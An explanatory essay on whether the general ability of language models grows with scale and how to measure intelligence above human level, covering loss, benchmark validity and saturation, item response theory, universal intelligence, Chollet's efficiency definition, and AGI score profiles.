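# Does general intelligence grow with the scale of language models, and how can it be measured beyond human level?

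## The two questions and the concepts they need

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a piece of text continues by training on very large collections of text. People use them to answer questions, write software and work on problems in science and mathematics. Developers have improved them in part by building bigger models and training them on more text with more computing power. This raises two questions. The first is whether general ability, meaning competence that carries over from one kind of task to another, grows as the models do. The second is how to measure that ability in a system that outperforms the people who write the tests.

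A test called GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, is relevant to both questions. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Random guessing among four options gives 25%.

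Suppose a new model gets 95%, and someone asks how intelligent it is and whether a model ten times the size would be even more intelligent. We can't answer either question from this score. The model did better than the specialists, but the test has almost no items hard enough to show how much better, and one score from one model is no evidence about the effect of size.

### Three claims that need separating

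Arguments about scale and intelligence often run three claims together:

- Scale causes general ability: give a model more parameters, data and computation, and it becomes more capable across the board.
- Scale can serve as a measure of general ability, or else loss can, the prediction error that training reduces.
- Some test can measure general ability independently of scale.

Scale might strongly increase ability and still be a poor measure of it, if better data or training methods let a small model overtake a large one. Similarly, fertiliser raises crop yields, but you can't work out the size of a harvest from the amount of fertiliser alone, because soil, seed and rain also matter.

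The claim about cause also depends on the claim about an independent test, because researchers can only find out whether ability grows with scale if they can measure ability without reference to scale. If "more able" just means "bigger", then bigger models are more able by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. When a test can no longer measure a model's ability, as with GPQA and the imagined model, it can't provide evidence about whether ability is still growing with scale.

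### What a language model learns, and what loss measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, which people don't have to label because the text itself supplies the right answers.

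This narrow exercise can teach a model a lot. A model that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some arithmetic, and one that can name the author of *A Room of One's Own* has picked up a fact about literature. A model will also learn whatever else the text contains. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men. Training rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true.

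The scale of a model has three parts. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Its training data runs to billions or trillions of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin list public collections of 156 billion and three trillion tokens. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

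Post-training and test-time compute also affect what a model can do, without changing its parameter count. In post-training, developers train a pretrained model further, for instance on instructions paired with good responses, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, mostly on longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

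Loss is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. The surprise at one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits because 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and certainty gives zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 2 bits are about 1.39 nats. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2 bits per token.

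Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of choices. It equals 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4. The model is then, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely words.

Loss is an attractive measure because it needs no examiner, changes smoothly, and falls as scale grows, following fitted curves called scaling laws. But there are two difficulties in treating it as a measure of general ability.

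Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split it the same way. For example, two models might each have a total surprise of 40 bits on the same sentence. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens, its loss is 4 bits per token and its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into 20 tokens, its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well.

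The other difficulty is that loss is an average over tokens. A thousand tokens of ordinary prose might include only one that requires arithmetic, the result of a sum. If a model learns to do the sum, and the probability it gives that token rises from 1/16 to 1, its loss on the token falls by 4 bits but its average loss falls by only 0.004 bits. Finding out whether small differences in loss correspond to large differences in ability therefore requires testing the ability directly.

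### Benchmarks and what their scores stand for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, its scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer, and its score is supposed to reflect multi-step mathematical reasoning. The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct.

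Whether we can conclude that a model can reason because it solves certain problems depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people claim it measures. Bean and colleagues give a small example of how this can fail. Candidates take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers, which such models struggle with.

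Inferring intelligence from a test score is harder than inferring a narrower ability, because nobody can observe intelligence directly, every test of it is a proxy, and people disagree about what the word should mean. Even for narrower abilities, researchers are inconsistent in how well they define and validate their tests. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

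A score can also be too high because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is publicly available online, and developers train their models on web text.

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on the same test as the model, under specified conditions. GPQA has at least two, 65% for specialists and 34% for non-specialists with web access. A model that scored 50% would be superhuman compared with the non-specialists but well below the specialists, so "superhuman" means little unless the writer names both the group and the task.

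A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but may all be stuck at a low score. They also distinguish saturation from human-level performance, because models that have all passed the human baseline may still differ measurably.

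Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, but that proportion depends on how they account for test size. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the margin of error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate that margin as if a test of 10,000 questions had only 100. If the best model on such a test scores 95% and the fifth-best 94%, the index is about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they class as very high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions would give an index close to zero for the same scores. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, but the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more reliable than the proportion they report as saturated.

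### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question alike. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams in the middle of the twentieth century, instead estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. In its common logistic form the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

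where *a*, the discrimination of the question, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that AI evaluation should adopt the method, use a version with an extra term for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

If a question has a difficulty of 5 and *a* equal to 1, a model with an ability of 5 has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a model with an ability of 6 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. On a hundred such questions, the two models would score around 50 and 73, a large enough difference to tell them apart. On a hundred questions with a difficulty of 0, their chances on each are 99.3% and 99.8%, so their expected scores differ by less than half a question. That difference is too small to show the gap in ability, even though the gap is the same.

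In this theory, the information that a question gives about ability is *a*² × P(correct) × P(wrong). Zhuang and colleagues use this formula to choose which questions to put to a model. In the example, a question that the weaker model has an even chance of answering correctly gives 0.25 units, and one that it answers correctly 99.3% of the time gives about 0.0066, so about 38 of the easy questions give as much information as one well-matched question. A question that everyone is certain to pass or certain to fail gives no information, because one of the two probabilities is zero.

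A perfect score supports only a lower bound on ability. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every normal question, so a perfect score fits an ability of 10 better than 5, and 100 better than 10, and no finite ability fits best.

The method has a clear advantage for measurement beyond human level because its scale contains no human standard. In the usual set-up, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the test-takers researchers used to fit the scale, and those can all be models. The fitted difficulties then describe how hard questions are for models, which may differ from how hard they are for humans. For example, Zhuang and colleagues mention that language models have had trouble telling which of 9.12 and 9.9 is larger.

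The method can also reveal faults in a test. If stronger test-takers do worse on a question than weaker ones, *a* comes out negative, and the answer key may be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found an annotation error in a reading comprehension test this way. But the method still needs questions hard enough to separate the strongest systems, and an answer key that is right for most of those questions. In its basic form, it also assumes that the answers reflect a single dimension of ability.

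### Four jobs that people do in a test

In an ordinary exam, people write the questions, know the answers, provide the standard of comparison and judge answers that a key can't cover. The benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues rely on people for these jobs to very different degrees. For 43% of the benchmarks, their authors wrote at least some new questions by hand, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing material. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match, which requires an answer key. Only 32% included a human baseline for comparison, and 13% used human ratings of the answers, fewer than the 17% that had a language model judge them.

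Each job that people do in testing a system may fail once the system is better than they are. Question writers may be unable to think of hard enough questions. The answer key may be wrong where the system is right, so that a better answer lowers the score. A human baseline cannot show how far a system is above it, and a judge may be unable to follow the system's answer.

Some of these limits enter when a benchmark's questions are chosen, as in GPQA. Its most widely used part, a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond, includes a question only if two independent specialists both answered it correctly and most non-specialists who tried it did not. Specialists can therefore already answer every question in it, and a model that knew far more than they do could at best give the same 198 answers.

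Scalable oversight is the research field that studies how to judge open answers. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes its aim as reliably supervising superhuman systems when human evaluators do not fully understand what those systems are doing. Rein and colleagues intended GPQA for this research, expecting its difficulty to allow realistic experiments on how specialists might get truthful information from a system that surpasses them.

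## Theory: what general intelligence could mean

Item response theory can put models on one scale without any human standard, but what the scale measures depends on the questions in the test, and the choice of questions depends on what the testers take general intelligence to be. Researchers have defined it in at least four ways: as success across all possible environments, as efficiency in learning, as a profile of human mental abilities, and as a rank among people. Each definition leads to a different measure, and some of the scales stop near human level while others extend beyond it.

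### Success across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions from the literature into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action.
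- μ is an environment, which sends the observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

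In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k²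 − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

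The formula doesn't refer to people, so its scale doesn't stop at human level. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would come on the scale. They suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

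A scale without a human ceiling could still put scores above human level too close together to be much use. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of all environments beyond a given complexity shrinks towards zero as that complexity rises. If two very strong agents both do nearly as well as possible in simple environments and differ only in extremely complex ones, their scores will be almost the same.

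Nobody can calculate the score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it contains no regularities. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, testers could generate environments at random, run an agent in each and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness took up this project in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and cautioned that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter's survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes an earlier, related test, the C-Test, which consists of sequence puzzles graded in difficulty by a computable kind of complexity. People have taken it, with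 intuitively reasonable results, but it only tests whether they can spot patterns, not whether they can act in a changing environment.

The dependence on a reference machine is harder to avoid. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a programming language, and the length of the shortest program depends on that choice. Switching languages changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. But if that translator is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Someone could design a language that describes chess in a single bit. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, all other environments together could have at most the same weight, and Deep Blue could outscore the agent with the table.

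Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how large the effect can be. AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on an unfavourable machine, and any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a machine that suits it. Because these machines are chosen to give extreme results, the proof doesn't show that ordinary choices would reorder agents, but it does show that a score is relative to the machine. Even a useless agent's place on the scale is a matter of convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that one natural choice of weights gives an agent that acts at random a score of 1/2.

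*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments by simplicity.

### Efficiency in learning

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. By the same reasoning, two language models that perform equally well in every environment are equally intelligent, even if one took a thousand times as much compute to train. Learning faster raises an agent's score only because the agent collects more reward while it learns.

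*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. To assess it, a tester needs to know the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has seen before, the system's priors (the knowledge it has before it starts learning) and its experience (its practice or training data). Suppose two people with no previous knowledge of chess reach the same standard, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. They would do equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, at least judging by chess alone.

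Skill acquired from unlimited data doesn't count as evidence of general intelligence. Chollet argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they have chosen, which hides how well the system generalises. In the extreme case, they could store the right response to every situation that can arise in the task, and the system would perform it perfectly without being better prepared for any other task.

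Chollet uses the same point to explain an old complaint, that critics stop calling a task a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A chess program may not have needed that ability, because its programmers supplied the intelligence. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, except the task of learning skills across a broad range of new tasks.

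Chollet's definition answers the question about scale differently from Legg and Hutter's. Training a model on ten times as much text might raise its score on every benchmark without making it more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because the extra experience may account for the extra skill. The conclusion is less clear if the model also learns unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples than before. It has become more efficient if only those examples count. But the definition also counts a system's priors and earlier experience, and pretraining on trillions of tokens contributes a great deal, whichever of the two it is classed as.

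Efficiency has no natural limit at human level. If people need five examples to work out an unfamiliar rule, and a system with the same starting knowledge needs two, the system is more efficient. But making the starting knowledge the same is difficult. Chollet's own test, the first of the ARC-AGI series, relies on priors chosen to be close to those people are born with. He presents it as a measure of human-like intelligence and recommends it for comparing machines with people. It is less suited to a system whose strengths come from priors that people don't have.

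### Profiles from human psychology

A more direct way to assess human-like intelligence is to test machines for each of the abilities that psychologists measure in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The paper tests ten broad abilities and scores each out of 10. The total is the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI.

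| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

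The profile is more informative than the total because a single percentage would hide differences between abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new information in long-term memory, which includes remembering the gist of a story or a user's corrections over time.

The AGI Score can't measure ability above human level. GPT-5 has 10 points out of 10 for mathematics, so a successor that solved problems no mathematician had ever solved would also get 10. The 43 points that GPT-5 lacks are all in other abilities, mostly memory, perception and speed. As a system improves, the score therefore increasingly measures its remaining weaknesses. Two systems that match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would both score 100%, even if one were far more capable than the other. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to define human-level AI rather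 than a superhuman combination of everything that educated people know.

Human psychological tests may also measure something different when a machine takes them. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter point out that these tests assume the candidate is not just a collection of algorithms for answering common test questions. That assumption is safe for a person, but a program could consist of separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that testers can write new questions or use the best tests available at the time.

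Adding up the ten scores also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should require adequate ability in every area, because a system with no long-term memory has a limitation that no amount of mathematics will remove. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

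Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven profiles more heavily. For a system with two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 40 at p = −1. Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. With this method, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is the total in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*.

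These lower figures depend heavily on how Fourati treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores and gets a geometric mean of 16%. If Fourati had used a number a thousand times larger, still a negligible level of ability, the mean would have doubled to about 32%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test, but two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing. Fourati does make a fair case that an ordinary average overrates uneven systems. However, the rescoring doesn't extend the scale upwards, since a system with full marks in every ability gets 100% for every value of p.

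*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a profile with a higher ceiling, made up of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. For each faculty, the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same private tasks under the same conditions. The system's score would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

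A score expressed as a percentage of people can distinguish an average adult from an exceptional one, which the AGI Score can't, but it still ends at 100%. It also becomes less reliable near the top, because a sample of 1,000 people has only ten in the top 1%. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. They consider requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample in every faculty, but note that it's hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. They also suggest that item response theory could produce the scores for each faculty, and its scale could extend beyond the best person.

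The framework also has no place yet for abilities that machines have and people lack, such as perceiving distance by lidar. Another problem is that Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their tools, so a model's measured intelligence would depend on its harness, the software that feeds it tasks and carries out its actions. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

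### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier framework from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by performance and generality rather than by separate faculties. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the performance thresholds. An "emerging" system matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system, the highest level, outperforms 100% of humans.

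Morris and colleagues apply these levels separately to narrow and general systems. Their table, which the blog Zbigatron reproduces, lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure system AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. A general system at the same level would be an artificial superintelligence, which the table lists as not yet achieved. The table lists the language models of the time as emerging AGI.

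This framework has only one level above all people. Stockfish and a program that beat Stockfish in every game would both be rated superhuman at chess, so progress beyond that point doesn't change the rating. The comparison group also changes, from skilled adults at the middle levels (for a specialised task, perhaps a small profession) to everyone at the top level. Testers can estimate a 90th percentile from a sample of skilled people, but they can't establish from a sample that a system outperforms every human.

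Generality is harder to define than performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues, who define it as the range of tasks for which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". The same model may therefore be general if the threshold is the 50th percentile and narrow if it is the 99th. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the use of only two categories, narrow and general, and propose five levels of generality instead. More levels would make the description finer, but someone would still have to decide which tasks to include and how to count them.

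### Whether minds can be ranked on one line

The same system may count as generally intelligent under one of these definitions but not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that generative AI already amounts to AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profiles or on skill acquisition. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details need independent checking. But the main point follows from the definitions themselves, because they describe different quantities.

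Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single quantity could represent general intelligence. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's view. There are many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. Combining them into one number requires a list of task types and a weight for each, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to choose either. A system that scores 3.56 under one scoring model will score very differently under another that is about as plausible. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve this. People are good at learning languages and bad at abstract logic, so a test built around human strengths favours humans.

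They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities and surprising failures even within a single subject. If they are right, a system may never resemble a person overall, and it may become far better than people at most things while remaining worse at a few. They conclude that a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They also conclude that a high IQ score doesn't prove that a system has broad abilities, even if IQ scores correlate with broader abilities in people.

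One reply is that some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the table above, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Fourati's penalties for unevenness don't reverse the order either, but they do change the size of the gap. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's. We can therefore rank one model above another when it is at least as good at everything on the list, but we can't conclude that it is "twice as intelligent". The ranking could also change if the list included a task that the older model did better.

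The other reply is that a single number loses much less information if models that are good at one kind of task are nearly always good at the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Statistical analysis, rather than a definition, has to establish whether the scores of AI models show such a general factor. Even a strong general factor would only summarise the tasks and models in the data, so a future system with an unusual combination of abilities might not fit it.

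### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that systems should perform well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that a real underlying trait explains success (realism). They argue that evaluation needs only generality. As evidence against relying on intelligence tests, they find that a model that beats another on ARC-AGI does not necessarily beat it on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. This is a reason not to treat ARC-AGI as a guide to everything, though human preferences don't directly measure general ability either.

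Their thought experiment is less convincing. Three engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third assumes that a hidden "athletic intelligence", a finite list of numbers, determines performance in every sport. Dhar and colleagues say that no such list can meet the conflicting demands of the three. But a list of three numbers, one for skill at each sport, would describe a robot's performance. It would explain that performance poorly, but that is a different objection. The example does show that someone can aim for broad ability without believing in a hidden trait.

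Dhar and colleagues give two mathematical definitions of generality, which can disagree. The simpler one is a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks, with performance on each task scored from 0 to 1. The other is 1 divided by the spread of the system's successes over tasks of increasing difficulty. This is meant to reward a system that succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then fails, over one with scattered successes. But the formula also penalises strength. A system that succeeds at every task up to a difficulty of 1 and fails at everything harder has a spread of √(1/12), or about 0.29, and a generality of about 3.5. A stronger system that succeeds at every task up to a difficulty of 4 has a spread of √(64/12), or about 2.3, and a generality of only 0.43, an eighth as high. The second definition therefore can't be used on its own to measure progress.

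Average performance avoids that fault, and has almost the same form as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, since both are weighted sums of success across tasks. Legg and Hutter derive the weights from the complexity of the environments, while Dhar and colleagues leave the distribution of tasks open, so that testers can choose a diverse sample and update it as uses change. This makes their measure practical, unlike Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still applies, because a different choice of tasks can give a different ranking. Average performance needs no human standard, and can distinguish systems above human level as long as the sample includes tasks on which even the strongest systems don't get a perfect score.

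## Benchmark scores: from language metrics to reasoning, mathematics and exams

Averaging a system's performance over a sample of tasks only works if the tasks are good. Researchers have replaced the standard sample every year or two since 2018, partly because models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one and partly because the old scores meant less than people had assumed.

### From matching text to understanding it

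For decades the usual score for a language model was its perplexity. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of newspaper text, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model without special training on that text. This was a large improvement in prediction, but it did not show whether GPT-3 could translate a sentence or follow an argument.

Translation researchers had a measure closer to an actual task, BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a machine translation with one or more human reference translations. It calculates the fraction of the machine's words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, reduced if the machine translation is shorter than the reference.

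Suppose the reference is "The doctor told him to stop smoking", and one system produces a good paraphrase, "His physician advised him to give up cigarettes". Only "him" and "to" match, so the fraction for single words is 2/8. For pairs it is 1/7, and no run of three or four words matches, which makes the whole score zero. Another system produces "The doctor told him to start smoking", which reverses the advice. Its fractions for runs of one to four words are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and its score is 0.64, higher than most translation systems achieve.

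The example is harsher than normal use, because Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole documents, ideally with several references. Over a large body of text, such accidents partly cancel out. ROUGE, Lin's 2004 measure for judging summaries, has the same weakness. It mainly counts how much of the reference appears in the machine's text, and in its single-word form it would give the paraphrase 2/7 and the reversed advice 6/7. Both measures also treat the human text as the best possible answer, so a system that translated better than the human translator would lose points wherever it improved the wording.

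GLUE, released by Wang and colleagues in 2018, avoids comparing wordings by relying mostly on tasks with fixed answers. Its nine tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman estimated the human baseline at 87.1, using crowd workers who had practised on a few examples. By July 2019 the model XLNet had reached 88.4. Wang and colleagues had already prepared a harder set, SuperGLUE, on which the human baseline was 89.8 and the best model initially scored 71.5. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline in January 2021, about 20 months after SuperGLUE's release.

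Passing the baseline did not show that the models understood sentences as the crowd workers did. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were relying on a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. They wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a leading model of the time, did far worse than guessing on such pairs, although it did well on the task's ordinary test questions.

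### Exams for models

SuperGLUE tested things that most adults can do without studying. The next benchmarks used school, university and competition questions, which initially left models more room to improve, but scores soon rose.

| Benchmark | Released | Best model at launch | Human baseline | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate for specialists) | over 90% |
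| GSM8K | 2021 | about 55% | not measured | 92% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% | 40% and 90% (two individuals) | 94.8% (o1, 2024, on 500 of the problems) |
| GPQA | 2023 (preprint) | 39% | 65% (specialists) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025, on the Diamond subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 8.3% | about 90% (specialists in their own fields) | 59.1% (Claude Fable 5.1, 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | about 5% | not measured at launch | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026, on a corrected set) |

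MMLU covered a wider range of subjects, from law to virology, but a model can answer a multiple-choice question from recall. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, contains problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic, so a model has to combine facts as well as retrieve them. MATH contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. Its human baselines came from a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics and a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

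MATH also shows that the trend in parameter count can be a poor guide to future scores, because other things that affect the score change too. Dan Hendrycks and others, who created the benchmark, extrapolated from the models they had tested that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, and concluded that making models bigger was not a practical way to get there. Professional forecasters were almost as pessimistic, predicting a best score of 12.7% for June 2022. That month Google's Minerva reached 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, about 10^23 times fewer than the extrapolation required. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, and had it solve each problem many times and give the most common answer.

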